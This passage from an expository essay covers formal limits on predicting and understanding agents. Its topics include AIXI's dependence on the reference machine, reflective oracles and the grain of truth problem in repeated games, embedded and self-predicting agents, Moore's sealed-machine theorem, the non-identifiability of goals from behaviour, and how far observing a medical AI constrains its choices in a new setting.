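While AIXI obeys, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds between them never change. If ε is 0.01, the odds stay at 100 to 1, and disobeying has an expected value below 0.01 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. AIXI therefore keeps pulling the left lever unless the expected value of doing so falls to about 0.01 or lower, and it never learns what reward the right lever gives.

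The same construction works for any computable policy. An agent that earns a reward for each correctly predicted bit can get stuck with a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The exception is an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, because expected later penalties don't affect its choices.

Only a small change of machine is needed. For ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter give a seven-bit interpreter that runs the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. This change would increase a forecaster's loss by at most about seven bits, while AIXI may lose most of its possible reward over its whole lifetime.

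Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" makes AIXI treat all actions as equally good. It uses a reference machine on which every program starts with m extra bits, where m is the length of AIXI's life. These bits determine which of AIXI's actions are flipped before the environment receives them. Since all patterns of flips are equally likely, no action affects the expected reward. This machine is much more artificial than the dogmatic one. Its shortest program has more than m bits, and the construction fails if AIXI lives longer than the designer planned.

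These results also make it hard for an outside observer to make inferences about an AIXI agent. For any policy and any finite lifetime, there is a reference machine that makes that policy AIXI's only optimal one, as long as AIXI has followed it so far. An observer who knew that Anna was an AIXI agent and what she found rewarding, but not her reference machine, could not rule out any way of playing chess from the theory alone.

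AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Adding a rule that forces it to explore can also raise its average performance to the best still achievable, whichever reference machine it uses. But the agent must then sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard of performance by falling into a trap, because the best result still achievable is then poor.

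### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't give both of their standard replies to two objections. When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of reference machine, defenders reply that all versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. When critics object that the prior is incomputable, defenders reply that computers can approximate it.

The convergence reply relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two observers agree about which events have probability zero, each must be certain that their forecasts will converge as they both see more of the same data. Any two versions of the universal prior, once normalised, meet this condition because each gives the other a positive weight.

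Computable approximations need not meet the theorem's condition. By Putnam's argument, each one gives probability zero to the infinite sequence produced by the agent that defeats it, but a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The theorem then no longer guarantees agreement. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart later showed that, in such cases, at least one of the observers must give some probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement.

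For example, one observer might treat every action as a fair coin toss, while another gives equal weight to the coin toss and to an agent that always plays 0. If every action is 0, the second observer becomes almost certain that the next will be 0 too, while the first always gives it probability 1/2. A serious approximation would detect such an obvious pattern, but it must miss some other pattern.

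Neth objects that requiring all approximations to exclude the same sequences would assume more about the world than that it is computable, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. One could also say that an observer's real beliefs follow the universal prior and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that any physical system could have such beliefs, since whatever it represents and acts on seems to be computable.

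The dilemma defeats the claim that the theory provides a universal prior for practical use. It is less damaging to the narrower aim of predicting people. Two observers could agree to consider only programs that produce each action within some generous time limit. Each could then use a computable mixture that covers all of these programs, and the convergence theorem would apply whatever weights they chose. This is an extra assumption, as Neth says, but it is plausible for people, who have limited time to act. The calculation would still be much too slow to be practical, and working approximations have to leave out far more than the programs that exceed the time limit.

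### Natural machines and background knowledge

Machine G and the dogmatic machine are both contrived, and nobody would choose one by accident. In an ordinary programming language such as Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. One could therefore require the reference machine to be natural, but there is no accepted exact definition of "natural".

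One proposal is to accept a machine only if a short interpreter connects it to some agreed standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. Judging by their own figures, the test would probably also accept some bad machines. The length of the dogmatic machine's description on the ordinary machine grows with the complexity of the policy it enforces, and a policy such as doing nothing is very simple. Markus Müller, the physicist who developed algorithmic idealism, tried to do without a standard. He imagined machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters making a simulation more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but found that none exists.

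Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data, an ideal they can approach but not reach. Sterkenburg replies that this gives very little guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation for some machine and some time limit. The theory is more useful for finding the limits of what can be inferred from a record, since if an ideal reasoner can't decide between two policies from that record, nobody else can either.

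The most practical defence is to use more background data. Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) suggests putting all our scientific knowledge before the new observations and predicting the continuation of the whole string. Suppose the observer reads a billion bits of other people's games before Anna's fifty. With a 100,000-bit interpreter between them, two machines can still differ by up to 100,000 bits, but that is now the limit on their total difference across everyone's games, including Anna's. If their predictions differ about chess or people in general, most of the difference should be gone before Anna's first move. A machine could in principle match the others' predictions for everyone else and have a strange bias about Anna alone, though it is hard to see why anyone would build one.

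The library would also include games by people who played both colours. These games would show how far a player's style with White carries over to Black, so the forecast for Anna's first game with Black would depend on evidence about other players and much less on the reference machine.

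## Predicting agents that are themselves predictors

A library of other people's games helps an observer predict a player when the observer's forecasts don't affect that player, but often they do. When Anna plays an opponent who has studied her games, each has to predict someone who is predicting them. Anna tries to guess what the opponent has learned about her, and the opponent tries to guess how she will use that guess.

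### The grain of truth problem

Matching pennies is about the simplest game of this kind. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ, so a player who could predict the other's choice would win every round. One player might try to predict the other by running the other's program. But if both do this, the first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a choice.

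A player can instead start with a list of strategies the other might be using and learn from experience which of them fit. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other this way, as long as each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategy the other really uses. They also proved that play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

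AIXI does not meet this condition when it plays against another AIXI. Its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than those probabilities. None of its hypotheses therefore contains an AIXI agent. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the convergence theorem no longer applies, so two AIXI agents need not learn to predict each other or approach an equilibrium. They may still do well in practice, because a computable rule among each agent's hypotheses might closely match the other's moves, but the theory does not guarantee this.

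Adding the missing strategy to the list doesn't solve the problem. If the second player adds the first player's strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and so does its best strategy. The new strategy may be missing from the first player's list. Adding it there changes the first player's best strategy, and so on without end. Each player needs a list that already contains the best response to any beliefs about the strategies on it.

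*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small list of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets, say, 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. Every strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A patient player who is sure that the opponent will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also on the list.

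If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the list no longer contains every strategy the agent may need. After a defection, the agent may now do better by cooperating once more to see whether the opponent returns to cooperation, but no strategy on the list does this. Leike and colleagues call such failures typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the agents it is learning about.

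### Reflective oracles

Their solution for large classes uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that programs can consult about questions they may be unable to answer themselves. A question to a reflective oracle specifies a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The difficulty is that T may consult the same oracle. For programs that output 0 or 1, the oracle must follow two rules:

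$$\Pr[T(x)=1] > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{yes}, \qquad \Pr[T(x)=0] > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no}$$

If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

The oracle sometimes has to answer at random. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then does the opposite of the answer, much like the agent that defeats any computable predictor. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first rule requires the oracle to always answer yes, a contradiction. If q is greater than 1/2, the second rule requires it to always answer no, which is also a contradiction. So q must be 1/2, in which case the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither rule applies.

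If a program may run forever without giving an answer, the oracle divides the missing probability between the possible outputs, so every program yields a complete forecast.

Leike and colleagues consider all the environments and policies that programs can generate using random bits and one particular reflective oracle. These include every computable policy. They also include the universal mixture over the environments and the best responses to it. To see how a best response can be in the class, suppose that a player expects a future reward of V(heads) from choosing heads and V(tails) from choosing tails, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary program that can only approximate these two numbers might never discover that they are equal, and so might never choose. With the oracle, the player can use a program that outputs 1 with probability

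$$\frac{1 + V(\text{heads}) - V(\text{tails})}{2}$$

and ask whether this is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must answer yes and the player chooses heads. If the values are equal, the oracle can give either answer, which does no harm because both choices are equally good.

A Bayesian agent that uses this class therefore has a grain of truth even if its world contains other agents like it. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one in the limit. At stage k, the program searches for answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2 to the power of −k. It checks these answers by running each program involved for at most k steps. If it can't extend its earlier answers without breaking a rule, it goes back and changes them. It returns to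 each stage only a finite number of times, so its answers converge, as estimates of M's forecasts do.

### Good forecasts and bad play

Agents that predict each other well can still play badly. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that another player exists. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds out of three. Both learn to predict their rewards accurately. Either could win every round by changing its moves, as long as the other kept to its routine. But both have dogmatic priors, like the one that kept AIXI on the left lever, so neither tries anything else.

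Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to correct a bad prior. If all the agents in a computable game do this, even without knowing its rules, the probability that each is playing close to its best response converges to 1. But they generally don't learn what the others would do in situations that never arise.

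The 2016 paper also stated, without a full proof, that ordinary Bayesian agents converge to equilibrium in repeated games whose rules they know. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues supplied the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They constructed a strategy that belongs to the class and works like a mixture of all the strategies in it. Each player uses this mixture to forecast the others. If the players can see one another's actions, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium.

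In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. Each player then correctly assigns a probability of about 1/2 to the other choosing heads next, which is as accurate as a forecast can be here but doesn't help either player win.

This result is surprising because a Bayesian player never has a reason to randomise. If one choice is better, the player takes it, and if both choices are equally good, either will do. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact in 2001 to prove an impossibility result. They added a small random amount to each payoff, so that the two choices almost never had exactly the same value and rational players stopped randomising. But if neither player randomises, at least one of them must fail to predict the other or fail to take advantage of a correct prediction.

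Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also affects the exact values of the choices, because it determines the forecasts for programs that never produce one, so it can make two choices exactly equal in value. The reply is mathematically valid, but an equilibrium that depends on exact ties is weak evidence about how people learn to predict each other.

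Another impossibility result, by John Nachbar, lists four properties that no class of strategies can have together in games such as matching pennies. One is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes choices the original would make with reasonable probability. The oracle's class lacks this property because it contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle expects from the t-th program on a list of all programs. Every deterministic program is on the list, so each one eventually makes a choice that this strategy would never make.

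All the players must also share the same oracle. The rules leave some answers open, so many reflective oracles are possible, and players with different oracles could fill in the same forecasts differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

### AIXI and its twin

AIXI would have trouble understanding its twin even if it could compute everything, because the formula treats the agent as separate from its world. Each environment program receives AIXI's actions as input and does not have to include the process that produces them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player. Researchers call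 such an agent a Cartesian dualist, after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

A critic on LessWrong argued that AIXI is a poor model of any agent with a body because none of its hypotheses contains AIXI, so no evidence could convince it that it exists. It might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it only considers what it would observe next and can't represent the end of its observations. Having a twin wouldn't solve this, because two physically identical AIXI agents could never fully understand each other, and neither could draw direct conclusions about its own computations from the other's. If an anvil destroyed the twin, the survivor would receive just another observation.

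One reader suggested giving several such agents mirrors, cameras and access to one another's inputs. The shortest program that explained everything might then describe all the agents in the same way, including the one doing the reasoning. After seeing an anvil turn another agent's inputs into garbage, an agent could conclude that it should avoid anvils.

An AIXI specialist who replied anonymously denied that AIXI needs to include itself among its hypotheses. The specialist argued that, for AIXI, death is the same as an endless series of blank observations with a fixed reward, which its hypotheses already cover. People don't fully understand their own minds either, and any learner might not realise that anvils are dangerous until one has fallen. Rewiring AIXI's robot so that one command had the effect of another would just give AIXI a different computable environment.

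The critic answered that AIXI would give endless blankness too low a probability. Every earlier run of blank observations has ended, so a program in which the next one never ends needs extra bits to encode that exception. Another defender of AIXI noted that humans survived for thousands of years while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, perhaps because evolution gave them protections such as pain. This defender also thought that AIXI could learn that the world can interfere with its actions, for instance by seeing its arm move differently than it had commanded.

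AIXI's defenders have the stronger argument about survival, at least when the agent gets some warning, because a robot can learn from small injuries to protect its computer without ever regarding the computer as itself. Their argument is weaker when an AIXI agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against its twin, another AIXI agent. AIXI never treats its own choice as evidence about which environment it is in, so deciding to cooperate gives it no new reason to think that the twin will cooperate. After many rounds of identical moves, it might learn a program in which the twin copies its move, which would predict the twin correctly even though the twin isn't copying. In a one-round game, the agent has no earlier moves to learn this from.

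One way to put AIXI into its world is to use the universal prior to predict its actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and test it in a simple world, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever it does, but joint AIXI may not. For some series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero, while the probability that ordinary AIXI gives always stays above some fixed positive number. The proof adapts the result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a string in which every second bit copies the bit before.

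As in that result, normalising the forecasts fixes the problem for deterministic environments. It is not known whether this also works for random ones. Wyeth and Hutter add that their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, while a real joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce such a series of actions. They have therefore shown that the usual guarantee fails, but not that the agent would behave badly.

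Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. Its actions are no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can represent agents like itself, and a program can approximate its behaviour in the limit. But this version still assumes unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how the theory would deal with an agent that improves itself.

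### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced in 2023, learns about its own behaviour as well as the world's. Instead of searching through all possible plans as AIXI does, it uses a mixture of policies, ζ, to predict its own later actions, alongside a mixture of environments, ξ. After a history h, it takes the action

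$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where Q is the expected reward if it takes action a now and behaves as ζ predicts from then on.

A self-predicting chess program that expects to play endgames badly will at first avoid exchanging queens. But whenever it reaches an endgame, it chooses a move at least as good as the play it had predicted for itself. It learns to expect these improvements and gradually becomes more willing to exchange queens. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's if its own policy is among those it considers and a technical condition holds about situations it doesn't normally reach. They also tested small approximations of both agents, and the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in two.

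Reflective oracles later provided a class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. But according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that the technical condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it still can't learn about other agents from its own actions. The "embedded" agents of Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and everything it observes. The agent updates its beliefs after every action as well as every observation. If the real universe, including the agent itself, has positive weight in the mixture, the agent's forecasts of the entire future converge to the true probabilities. Several such agents in the same world would learn to predict one another, including the effects of their predictions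 about each other.

### Learning about others from oneself

An embedded agent can give a universe more weight when the agents in it resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues measure this for an agent's policy π and the rest of its world ν, where w is the agent's prior:

$$S = \log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and its world consists of another agent with the same policy and other things that take 500 bits to describe. Described separately, the agent and its world take about 2,500 bits. A single program that describes both takes about 1,500 bits, because it needs to contain the shared policy only once. The similarity S is about 1,000 bits, and the limit on the agent's total prediction loss falls by the same amount.

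The limit may be far above the actual loss, and in some cases a large S doesn't change the forecasts at all. But taking similarity into account never makes predictions worse on average under the agent's own prior. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a universal prior over universes always links agents to their worlds to some extent, because worlds with similar agents have shorter descriptions.

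The assumption that another agent thinks like the predictor could help with situations that are absent from the record. An opponent who has only seen Anna play White might predict her play with Black by considering what they would do themselves. The forecast could be good from the first move if the two think alike, but otherwise the assumption would slow the opponent down in learning how she differs.

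Similarity also affects what an embedded agent does. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before. It assigns 80 per cent probability to the other player running the same program and making the same choice, and 20 per cent to the other player choosing by a fair coin toss. Before deciding, it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| How the agent treats its own choice | Expected points if it cooperates | Expected points if it defects |
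|---|---|---|
| As evidence about the other player | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| As unrelated to the other player | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the two choices have a 90 per cent chance of matching, so cooperating is better. With these payoffs, it stays better as long as the agent thinks the other player is more likely than not to be running the same program. The second row follows classical game theory, in which defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does.

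Meulemans and colleagues use the first method, evidential decision theory, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because it resembles the way current AI models predict actions and observations together. Since they chose the method rather than derived it, their mathematics doesn't settle the dispute with classical game theory. The copy that pulled levers was wrong to treat its own actions as evidence, because its pulls didn't come from the expert's knowledge. But when two players run the same program, each player's choice is evidence about the other's, even though neither causes the other.

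The convergence theorem requires the real universe to be among the hypotheses. This is harder to arrange for an embedded agent than for an outside observer, because the agent's prior affects its actions, which are part of the universe it is predicting. Changing the prior can therefore change which universe is real. Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. One extends reflective oracles to whole universes. The other is a "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use, and they prove that one exists. Planning also requires the mixture to give every possible history nonzero probability, and including a universe where everything is random ensures this.

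Even under all these assumptions, the agents may not cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games the agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes. For example, two agents might defect forever because each expects the other to defect no matter what. They would predict every move correctly but never learn whether the other would have responded to an offer of cooperation.

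## Different minds that produce the same behaviour

Two agents may defect forever because each expects the other to defect, or because both enjoy defecting, and an outside observer would see the same behaviour in either case. The convergence theorems cover only the events actually observed, so they guarantee good forecasts of both pairs without distinguishing between them. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how much an agent's behaviour can reveal about its internal workings, at first for very simple machines and later for agents with goals and beliefs.

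### Experiments on a sealed machine

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what someone can learn about a machine by experimenting on it without opening it. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the state determines the output. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not the states.

Suppose a box has one button and a lamp, and the lamp alternates between on and off for 1,000 presses. A machine with two states would do this, but so would one with about 1,000 states that counts the presses and keeps the lamp off after the thousandth. One more press would tell these two apart, but a machine that counts to 1,001 would still fit the results. Moore proved that for any finite set of experiments, other machines would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. *Bell's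 Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that observations can therefore set a lower limit on the number of states, which is two for this box, but never an upper limit.

*Building the Observer into the System* (2014) concludes that the next output of any sealed box can be a complete surprise. We can use Occam's razor to suppose that the box does only what it has done so far, but this is always a hypothesis. Moore's theorem rules out certainty about the box but still allows reasonable confidence. This is not a serious problem for Solomonoff induction, which offers only probabilities and would give the two-state machine most of the weight.

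An experimenter who knows the maximum number of states a machine can have can become certain of how it will behave. If a machine has r states that all behave differently, then for any two of them, some experiment of at most r − 1 inputs can tell them apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*. Two machines with at most 10 states each can be treated as a single machine with at most 20, so if they ever behave differently, some series of at most 19 inputs will show it. Someone who knows that the box with the lamp has at most 10 states can therefore press the button 19 times from the starting state and predict the lamp's behaviour from then on. If the box had two buttons, there would be 524,288 possible series of 19 presses, and the experimenter would have to return the box to its starting state before trying each one.

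Neither the limit on the number of states nor the resetting helps with a person. A mind with Landauer's 10^9 bits of memory could have as many as 2^1,000,000,000 states, so it could still behave unexpectedly after any experiment that fits into a lifetime. Nobody can return Anna to her starting state. This matters because an input can move a machine from two different states into the same one, after which no test can show which of the two it was in before. If Anna's coach asks why she avoids exchanging queens, the question may change how she thinks about it.

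An observer with only a finished record can't choose inputs. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) describes an algorithm for this case. It recovers the smallest machine with the observed behaviour if the record contains a "characteristic sample", a set of runs that reaches every state and shows how the states differ. But someone who doesn't already know the machine can't check whether the record contains such a sample. Even when it does, the real machine may have extra states that duplicate others, and no experiment from outside would reveal them.

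### Splitting a policy into goals and planning

Goals are harder to identify than states, because even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour may not reveal them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong imagine an observer who knows a person's whole policy and environment. This observer can predict every action, so would learn nothing more from watching.

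The observer now tries to split the policy π into two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p represents how the person chooses, including their biases and limitations, and turns any reward function into a policy. A split is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

Suppose Anna faces only two equally common kinds of position, one where she is ahead and one where she is behind, and in each she can exchange queens or keep them. When she is ahead, exchanging gives her an 80 per cent chance of winning and keeping gives her 60 per cent. When she is behind, exchanging gives her 20 per cent and keeping gives her 30 per cent. Anna always keeps the queens. She actually wants to win, but she overestimates her chances in complicated positions by 30 percentage points, so keeping always looks better to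 her.

At least four other splits give exactly the same policy. For each split, the last two columns of the table show what a helper who believed it would play on Anna's behalf, and how often she would then win.

| Explanation | What Anna wants | How she chooses | What the helper plays | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (true) | To win | Overrates keeping the queens, then picks what looks best | Exchange when ahead, keep when behind | 55% |
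| Indifferent | Nothing | Keeps the queens whatever she wants | Anything | 40–55% |
| Perfectly rational | To keep the queens | Picks the best action | Always keep | 45% |
| Perfectly irrational | To avoid keeping the queens | Picks the worst action | Always exchange | 50% |
| Reversed | To lose | Reverses her goal, then chooses like the overconfident player | Keep when ahead, exchange when behind | 40% |

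All these constructions work for any policy. For example, the perfectly rational split gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Every reward function is also compatible with every policy, because for each policy there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward.

Asking Anna what she wants does not reveal her goals, because her answer is another action, and a planner that reverses everything can produce the words "I want to win" as easily as any other planner. Mindermann and Armstrong show that watching her in new environments doesn't help either if she may be irrational in unknown ways. If she were perfectly rational, her choices in enough different environments would reveal her goals, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every reward.

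### Why simplicity does not choose the true split

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a split by its Kolmogorov complexity and find that the strange splits are about as simple as any split can be. Occam's razor therefore doesn't remove them, though it does remove most of the machines that count button presses.

Take any compatible pair (p, R). Running p on R gives the policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with the addition of a few instructions. A few more instructions turn the policy into a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero everywhere. Writing p_π for this indifferent planner, we have

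$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

for every compatible pair, where c is the length of the added instructions. Similar constructions work for the perfectly rational and perfectly irrational splits. The true split can therefore be at most c bits simpler than any of these three. The reversed split is also within c bits of the true one, since it differs only by two changes of sign.

The proof requires a reference machine on which these instructions are short. On a contrived machine, the true split could be the shortest program and the others could be enormous. Programs of about the same length can also have very different prior probabilities. If two changes of sign add ten bits, the universal prior favours the unreversed explanation by about 1,000 to 1. This advantage comes from how the machine handles minus signs, not from anything Anna did. If her true goals took fewer bits to write with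 the signs reversed, the same rule would favour the wrong explanation.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the true split is probably much more complex than the strange ones. In the example, "always keep the queens" is a very short policy, but the true split must also specify four chances of winning and the size of Anna's overconfidence. A real person has hundreds of biases of different strengths. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to specify how far each such effect leads them away from what they want. If this takes 1,000 bits more than the policy, and a strange split takes only 50 more, the strange split is 2^950 times as probable under the universal prior.

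This part is a conjecture, because nobody has an exact definition of a reasonable split. It could be wrong, since a person's brain may produce their behaviour from fairly compact goals and ways of thinking, and the shortest program for the policy might then work in the same way. Even then, the true split would only be as simple as the strange ones, to within c bits, so simplicity would still not identify it with any confidence.

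### The cost of pursuing the wrong goal

We can predict or reproduce Anna's play without knowing which split is correct, because all five produce the same moves. The difference matters to someone who wants to achieve Anna's goals better than she does, like the helper in the table.

The usual measure of such a failure is regret, the difference between the highest expected reward available and the expected reward the helper gets. Suppose the helper makes one choice between two actions and knows nothing about the rewards. If it exchanges queens, the reward could be −1 for exchanging and 1 for keeping, so its regret could be 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin reduces the worst case to an expected regret of 1, and no other method does better. Mindermann and Armstrong use a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which applies to any policy π that the helper follows:

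$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

So without assumptions about how the person plans, no policy can guarantee that the helper's regret will be less than half the maximum possible. This bound is for the worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, and a helper with sensible expectations about people should usually do much better.

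### Assumptions about how people choose

People often agree about what others want. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that they must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. For example, hardly anyone watching Anna would suppose that she wants to lose but always fails to.

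Machine learning researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better actions more often. The probability of an action then grows exponentially with its value. This assumption breaks the tie between the five explanations, but it gives the wrong answer in Anna's case. Suppose she keeps the queens in 20 games in which she is ahead. A noisily rational player who wanted to win would have less than a 50% chance of doing this in each game, so the chance of 20 in a row is below one in a million. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will therefore become almost certain that Anna prefers to keep the queens for their own sake. The observer has mistaken a systematic error for a goal, and a longer record would only increase their confidence.

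An observer can make more detailed assumptions that allow for particular biases, such as planning only a few moves ahead. Another method starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. These models can still be wrong in ways that behaviour doesn't reveal, so the observer has to justify them by other means. Mindermann and Armstrong warn that a mistaken model of a person can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

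A large library of other people's behaviour helps with forecasting, but it does not solve this problem by itself, because a reversed explanation fits everyone in the library just as well as it fits Anna. But the library also contains people's judgements about one another's goals, so an observer could learn to predict what a well-informed person would say Anna wants. Accepting that judgement as the answer is also a normative assumption, though a modest one.

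It has a drawback, because people don't always agree. In a study that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. These differences hardly matter for Anna's wish to win at chess. But observers may disagree about whether someone who keeps putting off a career change is afraid or content, and that person may not know either.

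### What a medical AI would do next

An observer might know an agent's goal and still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new setting, because the observer is unsure what the agent believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far observing an agent in one setting narrows down what it could do in another.

They assume that an AI chooses whatever its model of the world predicts will have the best outcome on average. The observer knows how the AI measures outcomes and has complete statistics on what followed each decision in the training setting. The AI is also "grounded" there, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct. These generous assumptions make the AI entirely predictable in the training setting.

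The paper defines two degrees of predictability for an agent in a new setting. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of the available decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Ruling out a decision requires a proof that holds for every internal model that fits the record.

Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is at either level 0 or level 1. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two internal models, V and W, that the AI might have. Each model divides patients into five equally common groups, which the observer can't see.

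| Patient group | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers in the record (A / B) | Recovers with the drug, model V (A / B) | Recovers with the drug, model W (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
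| All patients | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit the whole record and make the same predictions for groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is at level 1 anyway. The record doesn't show what would happen to the other three groups at level 1, and the models' predictions for them differ. The AI would choose treatment B for patients on the drug if it used model V, and treatment A if it used model W.

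The observer can calculate how far such guesses could go. To find the worst case for B, suppose that everyone whose blood pressure is normally at level 0 would recover with A and not with B. The smallest possible advantage of B over A is then

$$P_B(\text{level 1, recovers}) + P_A(\text{level 1, does not recover}) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$$

and the smallest possible advantage of A over B is

$$P_A(\text{level 1, recovers}) + P_B(\text{level 1, does not recover}) - 1 = 0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8$$

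The observer can exclude a treatment only if the other treatment's smallest possible advantage is above zero. This value is negative for both treatments, so the observer can exclude neither. The record still provides some information, since without it both values would be −1.

Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to an agent that sees some information c, such as a patient's age, before it decides. Let z be the value that the new setting fixes. Among the recorded cases with decision d, let q be the share that had both c and z, y the average outcome in that share on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the share in which the fixed variable had some value other than z. Write q*, y* and m* for the same three numbers under another decision d*. The observer can exclude d* if and only if some decision d satisfies

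$$\frac{q\,y}{q+m} \;>\; \frac{q^*y^*+m^*}{q^*+m^*}$$

The formula counts every case with another value as a failure for d and a success for d*. If d is still the better choice, no internal model that fits the record can make d* better.

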